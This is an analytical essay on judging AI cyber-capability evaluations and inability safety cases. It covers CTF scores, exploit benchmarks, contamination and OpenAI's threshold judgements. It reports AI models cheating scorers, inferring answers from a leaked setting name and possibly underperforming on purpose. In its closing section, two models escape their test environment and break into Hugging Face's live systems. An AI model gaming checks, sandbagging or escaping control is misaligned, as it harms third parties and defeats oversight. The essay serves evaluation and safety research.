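An agent is a model together with its scaffolding. Scores on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a hacking competition for high school students, show how misleading a weak agent can be. The benchmark's creators reported 40%, Google DeepMind 29%, and the team behind an elaborate agent called EnIGMA 72%. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research then reached 95% with a simple design, described in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They had the model write out its reasoning before each command, installed more tools and added a planning step.

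| Test | Setup | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's creators | GPT-4 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 | 29% |
| EnIGMA | Elaborate agent with interactive tools | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, basic agent, one attempt | 26 of 85 | 30% |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, basic agent, ten attempts | 43 of 85 | 50% |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o with o1-preview for planning, best agent, five attempts | 81 of 85 | 95% |

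The headline comparison overstates the agent's effect because the teams used different models, and because Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks that their agents had no fair chance of solving. If EnIGMA's 72 successes all came from the other 85 tasks, it would have scored 85% on those. The results for GPT-4o are a better guide to the agent's effect. GPT-4o solved 50% of the tasks in ten attempts with the basic agent, and reached 83% with better tools and written reasoning. The basic agent even made GPT-4o look worse than the older GPT-4, which solved 47% of the tasks on a single attempt.

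Turtayev and colleagues also removed parts of their best agent one at a time. It solved eight fewer tasks with the original method of reading commands out of the model's text, four fewer with 10 turns instead of 30, and three fewer without the extra tools. Without transcripts, an evaluator could easily have mistaken those eight formatting failures for a lack of hacking skill.

The paper described InterCode-CTF as saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to track further progress, and urged evaluators to move to harder sets. If a leading model did badly on it today, the setup would be the first thing to suspect. The benchmark still has some use for weaker models, and *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used it to measure how cheaply an attacker could improve an agent.

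They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a coding model with published weights, which solved 58% of 36 test tasks on one attempt. They then tried five kinds of improvement:

- more attempts
- more turns per attempt
- having the model rewrite its prompt after each failure
- training the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

Rewriting the prompt worked best, ahead of just trying again. It raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%, using eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The computing cost less than $36.

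Part of the gain comes from comparing several attempts with a baseline of one. The 40% is also a poor guide to how much a strong model would improve on hard tasks, because the test set was small and easy and the starting agent left room for improvement. But Wei and colleagues excluded outside knowledge, web browsing and human expertise, all of which real attackers can have. If a developer's reported failure comes from a single untuned agent, spending about $36 might be enough to overturn it.

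A tester can check whether the agent, rather than the model, caused a failure by comparing several agent designs. If the best design scores twice as high as the second best, another design could plausibly score higher still. Transcripts also help, because malformed commands, missing programs and repeated commands suggest that the agent is at fault. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for third-party evaluators, includes such elicitation experiments in test design. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

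### Attempts

When Turtayev and colleagues gave their basic agent ten attempts instead of one, GPT-4's score rose from 47% to 62% and GPT-4o's from 30% to 50%. Wei and colleagues found that each further attempt adds less than the one before. They recommend raising the number of attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and showing that it has stopped.

Some scoring rules hide rare successes. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky guesses. This rule is reasonable for measuring progress, but a model that solves a task in 10% of runs would fail to meet it 92% of the time. Anyone arguing that a model can't do a task should therefore report single successes too, since an attacker may need only one.

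If a fixed budget is split into more attempts, each one is shorter, and ten short attempts may miss what one long attempt would find. On the non-cyber benchmarks in the same study, splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, as it does in most CTFs. Testers should let the model correct a wrong answer within a run, since repeated submissions raised scores on those benchmarks by between 6 and 17 points.

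The number of relevant attempts depends on the target. An attacker with a copy of a program can test it as often as they like, whereas a login page may lock the account after a few mistakes. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two cases separately. Failure on a single attempt is reasonable evidence that an agent cannot get past the login page, provided it had a chance to practise elsewhere, but little evidence that it cannot exploit the copied program.

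### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some add separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous conversations. Either can stop a model from solving a capture-the-flag challenge that it has the skill to solve. Counting such a failure as inability would be circular, because the threshold is used to decide whether the model needs safeguards.

The best check is to test the model with its safeguards off. AISI disables developers' cyber classifiers in its evaluations, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Disabling classifiers doesn't remove refusals learned in training, so testers also need to search the transcripts for them. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals as well as faults in how agents used their tools.

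Refusals can lower a model's average score by at most the share of runs it refused, so a model that refused 10% of runs would have scored at most 10 percentage points higher without refusals. This limit is less reassuring if the refusals cluster on the tasks closest to a real attack, because those tasks matter most to the decision.

### Broken tasks and infrastructure

Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were unavailable, two required interpreting images, and one depended on a website that had changed. Their best agent solved 81 tasks, which is 95% of the remaining 85 but only 81% of the full 100. Teams also disagree about which tasks to exclude. Google DeepMind kept 81, and Wei and colleagues kept 90.

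A broken task looks the same as a hard one in a table of results. The most direct check is to run a known solution in the same environment, immediately before and after the model's attempts. Another check is to look for tasks that an older model solves and a newer one fails. AISI finds such reversals on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Many could be due to chance or real differences between models, but a fault in the test would produce the same pattern.

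Infrastructure can also fail partway through a run. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a single model response had hit a 90-minute time limit, so that the interrupted runs didn't count as failures. AISI warns that bugs can make a pass rate understate what a model can do in the real world, which is one reason it now analyses transcripts as well as scores.

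### A human helper

A model that fails alone may succeed if a person helps it past one obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial control systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. AISI therefore cautioned that the result did not necessarily show weakness with industrial systems. A tester could check by starting the model after the section that stopped it, or by giving it one hint. The tester would need to report any success separately, since the model had help.

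A helper may not need any expertise. In a study by RAND, an American research institute, people worked on CTF tasks for up to eight hours with the help of the leading chatbots of August 2025, and almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, solved all of the same tasks using models available in April 2026. Each task took under an hour, and together they cost less than $20.

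The person supervising the agent used prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. In an unattended test, a hung process could have ended the run and counted as a failure. The comparison with the earlier study shows that people's failure with a chatbot is poor evidence about what they could do with an agent a few months later. It does not show how much the supervisor mattered, because the models and the agent software had both improved since then.

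### Further training

A model may fail only because it lacks a little practice. Wei and colleagues trained their model on 33 successful runs from a separate set of 54 practice tasks. After five passes through this data, the model beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts they tried. After ten passes, it did better on a single attempt at the practice tasks, but its solutions became less varied and it gained less from repeated attempts. A tester who tries further training should therefore measure both single and repeated attempts, or the training may seem to have made the model worse.

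AISI saw a larger change when it received a newer version of Mythos Preview. The first version had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one finished it in 6, a difference that could easily be chance. But the newer version completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A failure by one version of a model may therefore be out of date before the developer releases the final version.

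Testers cannot detect this kind of hidden ability from a transcript. They have to train the model and test it again on tasks that were not in the training set. Even then, training works best where examples exist. Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers can train a model on known vulnerabilities, but argue that nobody can train one on types of vulnerability that humans have not yet discovered.

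### Classifying the failures

After checking for these problems, a tester can sort the failures by cause. Suppose a model had one run at each of 40 tasks and solved 12, for a score of 30%. Of the 28 failures, 9 reached the token cap, 4 were refusals and 3 involved broken tasks. In the other 12, the model followed a wrong idea or gave up with plenty of budget left. Only those 12 are good evidence that it lacked the skill, and it might solve even those tasks with a better agent or more attempts. Leaving out the other 16 failures, the model scored 50%. If it could have solved all 16 of those tasks, its score would have been 70%, so a claim that it can solve only 30% of such tasks has little support.

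Published failures often come with too little information for this. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* announced a suite of realistic attack scenarios that no tested model had solved. The tasks may well be very hard, but the announcement does not give the token budget, the number of attempts or the agent design, and it leaves further details to a later publication. To judge whether a failure like this shows inability, a reader can ask:

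1. Was the success rate flat or still rising at the largest budget? If it was rising, the score is only a lower bound. If it was flat, could a turn limit, a timeout or poor handling of long histories explain it?
2. Did the testers try several agent designs, with enough attempts for the score to level off, and report the best result?
3. Were the safeguards off, and how many refusals remained?
4. Did someone read the transcripts of the failed runs and confirm that a known solution worked in the same environment?
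5. Did the testers classify the failures, and how many were left in which the model had a fair chance and still could not do the task?

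## Checking whether a success is a sound lower bound

Successes are easier to interpret than failures, because a model that reaches the flag has shown it can do something. But a success bounds capability from below only for the skill the model used, under the conditions in which it used it. For example, solving a task about breaking into a web server shows that a model can find flaws of that kind only if it found the flaw itself, rather than repeating a published solution it remembered.

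OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the company's evaluations a lower bound on capability, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might have brought out more. It also warns that one of Astra's cyber scores may be artificially inflated. Both problems can affect the same score, so an evaluator who has considered only elicitation cannot yet call it a lower bound.

### Contamination and the ExploitBench scores

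Contamination is a particular risk in tests built from real, catalogued flaws, because researchers often publish explanations and working attacks after the software's maker fixes a flaw. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is such a test, built from 41 fixed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8, a description of the flaw and the code change that fixed it. It earns credit for up to 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target.

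OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, five attempts at each flaw and credited each model with every ability it showed on any attempt. One case of code execution earned full credit for that flaw. Astra scored 100%, so it achieved code execution on every flaw at least once, but it may have failed the other four attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead charts the average share of abilities shown across attempts on the same benchmark.

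OpenAI suspected contamination, citing a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but recalled a different known flaw and achieved code execution through it. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a commentary by the security company Socket, calls this impressive but weaker evidence of solving an unfamiliar problem. That seems right if the threshold concerns zero-days. But recalling an old flaw is a real ability against a system that nobody has updated for a year, and the success is a fair lower bound on that ability.

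To reduce the problem, OpenAI built a second set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the scores on both sets.

| Test | What the score counts | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | Partial credit, best of five attempts | 100% | 78.5% |
| June–August 2026 set, 20 flaws | Code execution | 39.0% | 5.5% |
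| The same 20 flaws, with fewer limits on Sol | Code execution | Not reported | 11.5% |

Contamination may not explain all of the 61-point drop in Astra's score on the new set. The new set only counts code execution, while the original also gives credit for partial progress. Some of the 20 flaws may not permit code execution, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%. The new score is also probably an average over repeated attempts rather than a best of five, since 39.0% of 20 is 7.8, which is not a whole number of flaws.

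The new set gives a fairer comparison of the two models. Sol's 5.5% on it is too low, because its runs hit a limit of 300 turns (a turn is one round of reasoning plus one tool use), and OpenAI says real customers would not face that limit. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%. Astra's rate is about 3.4 times that. On the original set, Astra's score was only 1.3 times Sol's, partly because scores could not go above 100%. The correction makes Astra's score much lower but still shows a large gain over Sol.

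Twenty flaws is a small sample, though. If we cautiously assume that repeated attempts at the same flaw add no information, and treat the two models' results as independent, the 95% interval for the 27.5-point gap runs from about 2 to 53 points. The gain is probably real, but its size on other recent V8 flaws is very uncertain.

Astra also found and used two zero-days during these runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It could not have learned them from published write-ups, so they are better evidence than the 39.0% that it can discover flaws. They don't show how often it can discover them.

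### Hints, planted flaws and stated goals

When a model succeeds with a hint, its success is a lower bound on an easier skill than succeeding without one. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites an old result in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical, publicly known flaws with a description of each flaw and 7% without one. Both figures can be sound lower bounds, but only the 7% applies to an attacker who doesn't know what to look for.

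The code change that ExploitBench supplies is a bigger hint than a description, because it points to the faulty lines. Many of these changes also include a test that triggers the flaw. All nine models in Lee and Brumley's main experiment reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. They treat reaching that code as the floor of their scale rather than a result.

Evaluators also give hints by accident. In one of its biology tests, OpenAI asked models to pick out which of five protein designs bind to a target, without telling them how many do. OpenAI analyzed the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had inferred the answer from a setting whose name contained "single_true".

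Planted flaws and stated goals also make a task easier than a real attack, but a CTF challenge does not need a planted flaw. All but one of the flaws in the 22 CTF-style challenges of OpenAI's Sandbox Bench are zero-days. Astra solved 10 of the challenges and Sol solved 1. These results are much closer to a lower bound on the ability to find new flaws, although the models had the source code and knew that each challenge had a flag to recover.

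### Missing defenders and weakened targets

ExploitBench leaves V8's built-in protections switched on, but nobody watches for the attack or responds to it. A model could therefore get full marks with an attack that a company's security team would notice within minutes.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some evidence that this matters. On Irregular's short, focused tasks, Astra averaged 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for Sol. On the evasion tasks, the two models scored almost the same, at 52% and 51%. An evaluator who saw only the exploitation scores might well have expected evasion to improve too. If an attack had to get past three independent monitoring systems and the model evaded each one 52% of the time, the attack would get past all three only about 14% of the time, even if every exploit worked.

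Targets may also lack some of their usual protections. In a browser test supervised by OpenAI's experts, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Without that second test, the result would have been a lower bound only for the weaker build. One of Irregular's browser successes has the same limitation. Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a full attack on an ordinary configuration would have needed another flaw.

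Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts reported successes against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, whereas Irregular tested it without public internet access. If OpenAI's successes are sound, Irregular's failures do not invalidate them, because one working setup is enough to establish a lower bound.

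OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, so the results are lower bounds on what Astra can do, but not on what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

### Cheating the scorer

A model can sometimes score points without doing the task. METR (2026) estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

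Lee and Brumley designed their grader so that common forms of cheating earn no credit. To get credit for reading protected memory, for example, a model must return a secret number chosen at random by the grader in each of three rounds, with a new number and memory layout each time. Across 615 runs, models submitted 429 programs that relied on a fixed memory address, and none received credit. The three-round rule also denies credit to real attacks that work only some of the time, but this is acceptable in a lower bound because it makes the score too low.

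The grader has a gap, although Lee and Brumley argue that its design removes the need for a separate check that the model used the intended flaw. The grader verifies code execution by checking that the model's code ran, whichever flaw the model used, and Astra got its code to run through a flaw it had memorized.

Other tests do check how the model succeeded. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of several hundred known flaws, a success counts only if the model retrieves a flag and an AI judge confirms that it exploited the intended flaw. Under this rule, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. For SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in JavaScript engines, OpenAI added an agent that audits the model's work and checks whether repairing the intended flaw stops the attack. If the attack still works after the repair, the model must have used something else.

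A strict check that marks every unintended solution as a failure can miss serious hacking capability. An unintended solution may be a shortcut, but it may also exploit a zero-day, which is more worrying than the intended solution. Evaluators should record these successes separately.

### Fresh and private tasks

Fresh tasks are the most direct remedy for contamination, but they become less effective as models are trained on more recent data. OpenAI's June–August set, for example, will offer little protection for a model whose training data runs to the end of 2026. The set also doesn't change other test conditions, so the model still has a specified flaw to work on and faces no active defenders.

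Private tasks can stay useful for longer if nobody leaks them. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Its 262 tasks come from 19 privately developed programs, with variations in things such as compiler settings and software protection. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. This is good evidence of skill at analysing programs, but not of skill at attacking them. Because many of the tasks share a program, the effective sample size may also be closer to 19 than 262.

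In both kinds of task, a model can still use general techniques it learned from older flaws. The tasks don't need to prevent this, because human experts rely on such techniques too, and a model that can apply them to a new flaw has a skill an attacker could use.

### Reading transcripts

Reviewing what the model did can show which skill a success demonstrates. It can also raise the lower bound, for example by revealing that the model used a zero-day.

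Transcripts are less useful for ruling out contamination, because a model can reproduce a solution without mentioning where it came from. Lee and Brumley saw models drawing on general techniques rather than copying known attacks, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. If newer models write down less of their reasoning, a transcript with no sign of recall becomes weaker evidence that none took place.

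### Real systems without planted flaws

An evaluator can avoid planted routes by testing models on real products. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* does this with phones, routers, databases, browsers and other current systems. For each challenge, Irregular sets the system, the security outcome that counts as success, and the model's starting access, tools and budget, but does not tell the model which flaw to look for or how to attack. For example, a model might start inside a phone app with no special permissions and have to get a file from the Downloads folder. The model proves success by recovering a hidden value that only the required outcome would reveal.

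Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Not all of these solutions involved zero-days, because some challenges use older software versions with known flaws and test whether the model can exploit them in a realistic configuration. Irregular distinguishes between the two, and readers need that distinction before they treat the total as a lower bound on a model's ability to discover vulnerabilities.

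This design makes difficulty hard to judge. A designer who plants a flaw knows roughly what solving the task requires, but Irregular has to predict difficulty from features such as the programming language and how closely experts have already examined the code, then revise its estimate after seeing how models succeed. Sol solved 14% of the challenges that Irregular had labelled Easy, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. If the labels were accurate, success rates should fall as difficulty rises, but Sol's barely changed and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Chance may explain part of this, but the "Hard" label alone doesn't make a success strong evidence of capability, so an evaluator should also look at what the model did.

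Results also go out of date. Once someone discloses a flaw, the same challenge tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw rather than discover a new one. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. FrontierCyber still gives the model a stated goal, and Irregular says it could add penalties for triggering alarms or monitoring.

### Capability ladders

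A capability ladder records how far a model got, so the evaluator can state which skill it showed. In ExploitBench the 16 abilities fall into five tiers:

1. reaching the faulty code
2. triggering the flaw
3. gaining some control inside V8's protective sandbox
4. reading or changing memory beyond the sandbox
5. taking control of the program and running code of the attacker's choice

These distinctions can change a result substantially. In Lee and Brumley's main experiment, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws but never achieved code execution. It would have scored 66% on a benchmark that counted triggering a flaw as success and zero on one that required code execution. Claude Mythos Preview would have scored 90% and 44%, respectively. Anthropic likewise notes that triggering a flaw shows that it is reachable but not that an attacker could use it to cause harm.

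Averaging the tiers into one percentage hides much of this detail. A model that shows 12 of the 16 abilities on every flaw but never achieves code execution scores 75%, while one that achieves code execution on 30 of the 41 flaws and shows none of the abilities on the rest scores 73%. The second model is far more dangerous, so a report should give the number of flaws at each tier as well as the average.

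The ladder also covers only the middle of an attack. It starts after someone else has found the flaw and ends when the model's code runs on one particular version of V8. Lee and Brumley do not measure whether an attack would work on a slightly different version, avoid security software or keep its access afterwards. They warn against reading the scores as success rates in real attacks.

### Stealth and persistence

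Even a success that passes all these checks may overstate the danger. A real intruder often has to stay unnoticed for weeks and keep access after the victim restarts a machine or changes a password, and CTFs rarely test either. Siddik argues more broadly that cyber benchmarks, taken together, do not estimate the real-world risk from autonomous attacks. On this view, a high score shows that a model is good at one part of an attack, which may not be the part that limits attackers most.

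How much this objection matters depends on the wording of the threshold. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which the company judged Astra to have reached, through exploit development alone. That condition does not mention stealth or persistence, so a model could meet it without either. The objection is strong against a claim that a model meets the threshold's other condition, which concerns whole attacks, because an attack that defenders would stop halfway would not succeed from end to end.

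Even when a threshold is narrow, some successes do not show that a model meets it. A model that exploits known flaws after being shown the fixes has not shown that it can find zero-days, however stealthy it might be. Under a threshold based on added harm, such as Google's, a model's lack of stealth matters less if its users already know how to stay hidden.

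## Building an inability argument from failed tests

Passing a test can show that a model meets part of a threshold, but to place a model below the threshold, a developer has to argue from what it failed to do. An inability argument is a structured case that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. The category comes from *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors. The paper also lists other grounds a developer could give: control measures prevent the harm, the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

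In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues from GovAI and AISI turned the inability argument into a safety case template for AI hacking. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* describes this kind of argument as the one people already make implicitly whenever they use capability tests to call a system safe. Writing the argument out shows which claim a failed CTF supports and which claims need other evidence.

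### From the objective to the score

The template starts with the objective that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Goemans and colleagues state the objective in words because nobody can yet evaluate a numerical risk threshold reliably. They leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Goemans and colleagues then separate conventional attacks, which use techniques people already understand, from novel ones, which resemble nothing seen so far. A developer can list the main kinds of conventional attack and test for them. It can't do this for novel attacks, so it has to watch for them after release, revise the case if one appears, and be ready to take the model offline quickly. They concede that harm could spread faster than monitoring catches it, and that developers have strong incentives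 not to withdraw a product.

For conventional attacks, the developer next defines a set of risk models, each with a threat actor, a type of harm and a target. One might involve a data analyst who uses the system to find and exploit flaws in a power company's network. For each risk model, the developer picks proxy tasks and sets the score that would count as dangerous. It also chooses the evaluation settings, in which the system may work alone, work with some human help, or assist people in an uplift study. If the scores then stay below the dangerous level in every setting, and the developer can defend each earlier step, the failures support the objective.

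The score that counts as dangerous depends on who is using the system. Goemans and colleagues rank threat actors in tiers and say a system provides uplift when it lets an actor perform at the level of a higher tier.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | Someone with no coding or security skills, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
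| Technical non-expert | A data analyst or engineer with little knowledge of security | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years of professional experience, or a less skilled criminal | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | A specialist with 3–10 years of experience | Up to $1,000 |
| Cybersecurity expert | Listed without a definition | Not stated |
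| Moderately resourced state | A state or commercial intrusion company with many specialists | $1–10 million and several months |
| Well-resourced state | A state with experts in every part of the field | $10 million–$1 billion and years |

The first four tiers have the same budget and differ in skill, which an AI system could supply. The tiers do not account for the number of attacks, so a system that let an apprentice carry out a hundred apprentice-level attacks instead of one would provide no uplift by this definition. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for a framework that also covers larger and more frequent attacks. A developer would need such a framework to argue that a model is below OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns bottlenecks to scaling.

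### One branch in full

The branch that Goemans and colleagues work out concerns a technical non-expert who attacks critical national infrastructure.

| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Every branch together, plus monitoring for novel attacks |
| Risk model | The system cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level or above at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | The claims below |
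| Proxy tasks | With the system, the non-expert stays below the apprentice score on one set of CTFs about finding flaws and another about exploiting them | Test results |
| Fit of the tasks | CTF scores predict success against real infrastructure, and the apprentice score is accurate | Experiments with people from each tier, expert opinion |
| Evaluation settings | The settings cover the ways a non-expert would use the system | Expert opinion |
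| Results | The scores stayed below the apprentice score, and the testing had no serious errors | Test records, independent review |
| Elicitation | The evaluators got as much out of the system as a non-expert could, and it did not underperform on purpose | Records of the attempts, reviewed transcripts, further training |

In an invented example with 40 tasks about finding flaws, non-experts without the system solve 4, apprentices solve 14, and an agent overseen by a non-expert solves 9. The 31 failures support only the claim that the agent and non-expert together stayed below apprentice level. Even that is uncertain, because the 95% interval for 9 out of 40 runs from about 12% to 38%, which includes the apprentices' score of 35%. The failures don't show that the system is useless to an attacker, since it more than doubled the non-expert's score.

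A failed task supports the branch only if an apprentice would probably have solved it. At most 14 of the 31 failures can meet this condition, because apprentices solve only 14 of the tasks. The remaining failures, at least 17, are on tasks that apprentices fail too, so they are not evidence of a difference between the tiers. A developer could make a suite look reassuring by filling it with such tasks.

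Goemans and colleagues treat every claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions attach probabilities. This branch needs at least six supporting claims to hold: the tasks fit, the apprentice score is accurate, the settings cover real use, the results contain no serious errors, elicitation was good enough, and the system did not deliberately underperform. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 74%. The remaining 26% is the chance that at least one claim is false and the argument fails, not the chance that the system is dangerous.

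### The two weakest links

A second team can catch testing errors by rerunning the suite. It is much more difficult to check that the proxy tasks are no harder than the real attack, or that the evaluators elicited as much capability from the model as attackers could, because both claims depend on what happens outside the laboratory.

One well-documented case could refute the claim that failure on the proxy tasks implies inability. For example, a technical non-expert might fail the CTFs with the system's help, then use it to break into a real power company. An experiment could also refute the claim by showing that CTF scores don't predict performance on realistic networks, as could evidence that the tasks contain an obstacle real attackers do not face.

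A mistake in the apprentice score would be equally damaging. In the invented example, the researchers might have recruited apprentices who enter CTF competitions as a hobby. If ordinary apprentices would solve only 8 tasks, the same 9 successes would count as uplift against that baseline. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the system does badly on, and that separate scores may miss skills that are more dangerous in combination. They recommend that outsiders validate the choice of tasks.

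Goemans et al. require evaluators to match the elicitation that the threat actor in the risk model could foreseeably do, and accept limited effort for less sophisticated attackers. Accepting limited effort now looks too lenient, because Wei et al. and Sperisen et al. both got strong results for a small part of the template's $1,000 budget for a non-expert.

If the argument is meant to cover the most capable attackers, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools, agent software and training until no known method would predictably bring a large gain. Even then, a state that can train the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities may get better results than the evaluators did.

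The claim about elicitation fails if anyone with the attacker's resources scores above the dangerous level. Evaluators can look for such scores on public leaderboards, but people with the best methods may have reasons not to publish their results, so finding none only weakly supports the claim. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds conservatively to allow for this.

### OpenAI's case that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical

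OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, places Sol, then the company's flagship model, at High but below Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not use the template, but its argument has a similar structure. A model can reach Critical by meeting either of two conditions, so ruling Critical out means excluding both. The zero-day condition concerns exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, and the whole-attack condition concerns novel attacks on hardened targets when the model is given only a high-level goal.

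The CTFs could not provide evidence that Sol lacked a capability, because Sol solved 96.7% of OpenAI's set. OpenAI had built that set from 63 tasks that an earlier model rarely solved. It did use the scores in its argument about two smaller models, Terra and Luna. Because they did worse than Sol on tests such as the CTFs, OpenAI applied its rule-out for Sol to them as well. This is reasonable as long as the smaller models are not better than Sol at anything the CTFs leave out.

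The main evidence came from VulnLMP, an internal evaluation on real, widely used software, including browsers. Sol had the source code and a system that could keep many lines of investigation going for days. Crashes counted only as leads. To earn stronger credit, Sol had to prove reproducibly that an attacker could exploit the underlying flaw.

Sol found credible memory flaws and turned some of them into controlled building blocks for an exploit. But it did not produce a working critical-severity exploit for any of the tested projects in their standard configurations. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement about which leads to pursue in depth, how to turn crashes into something controllable, and which bugs to discard.

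| Evaluation | What Sol did | Bearing on the rule-out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CTF set | Solved 96.7% | None for Sol, but it ranked the smaller models |
| VulnLMP | Built parts of exploits but no complete critical one | Main evidence on the zero-day condition |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Solved 19 of 197 challenges, including 4 of 67 Hard and 0 of 9 Elite | Mixed, because the successes included serious zero-days |
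| AISI's The Last Ones | Completed 7 of 10 attempts | Shows that Sol can attack a weakly defended network |
| AISI's Doing Life | Completed none, but reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts | Some evidence on the whole-attack condition |

The zero-days in Irregular's test do not contradict the rule-out. One let users with read-only access change and delete data in a widely deployed database. Another let a malicious phone app read other apps' private data. The zero-day condition requires exploits of all severities in many hardened systems, so a model can find serious unknown flaws without meeting it.

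Sol's failure on the Elite challenges is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. If the nine challenges were a random sample, failing all of them would still be compatible with a 28% success rate on others like them. More importantly, Irregular reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had not solved an Elite challenge either. OpenAI had already placed Astra at Critical by then, so failing these challenges cannot show that Sol is below Critical.

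VulnLMP is stronger on the first weak link, because real software is a much closer proxy than a puzzle. But browsers are among the most heavily examined programs, and some hardened, critical systems may be easier to break into, so failing against a browser does not show that a model would fail against those systems. VulnLMP also tests vulnerability research rather than whole attacks, so the published case on the whole-attack condition is thinner. It rests largely on Doing Life and on Irregular's finding that Sol had trouble with hardened targets and with organising an operation.

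The case is weaker on elicitation. OpenAI says VulnLMP uses high computing budgets, but does not give the number of projects, runs or tokens. It also calls its evaluations a lower bound on capability, as it later did for Astra, but ruling out a capability requires an upper bound. OpenAI's conclusion holds only if better elicitation could not have supplied the judgement that Sol lacked. A skilled human attacker might supply that judgement, but a model that needed such help would not meet the zero-day condition.

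When AISI introduced the template, it warned that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold. Sol was fairly close, since it could already build parts of exploits for hardened software. However, OpenAI did not rely on inability alone. When it announced the model in June, it limited its claim about Chromium and Firefox to "the conditions tested" and acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every use. It gave that uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

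### What the July intrusion changed

The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 8 July, one day before the date on the system card, when two models started to escape from OpenAI's test environment. One was Sol and the other was an internal research prototype that OpenAI describes as highly capable and comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI was running both with some safeguards off to measure their full capability. OpenAI says the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

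In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the July escape to an agent running the prototype, and says that agents running the prototype and agents running Sol both took part in the intrusion that followed. Sol therefore contributed to a successful attack on real systems, but the account does not establish that Sol could have carried out the whole attack alone.

The intrusion falls well short of the zero-day condition, which requires exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems. The agents found unknown flaws in a few systems.

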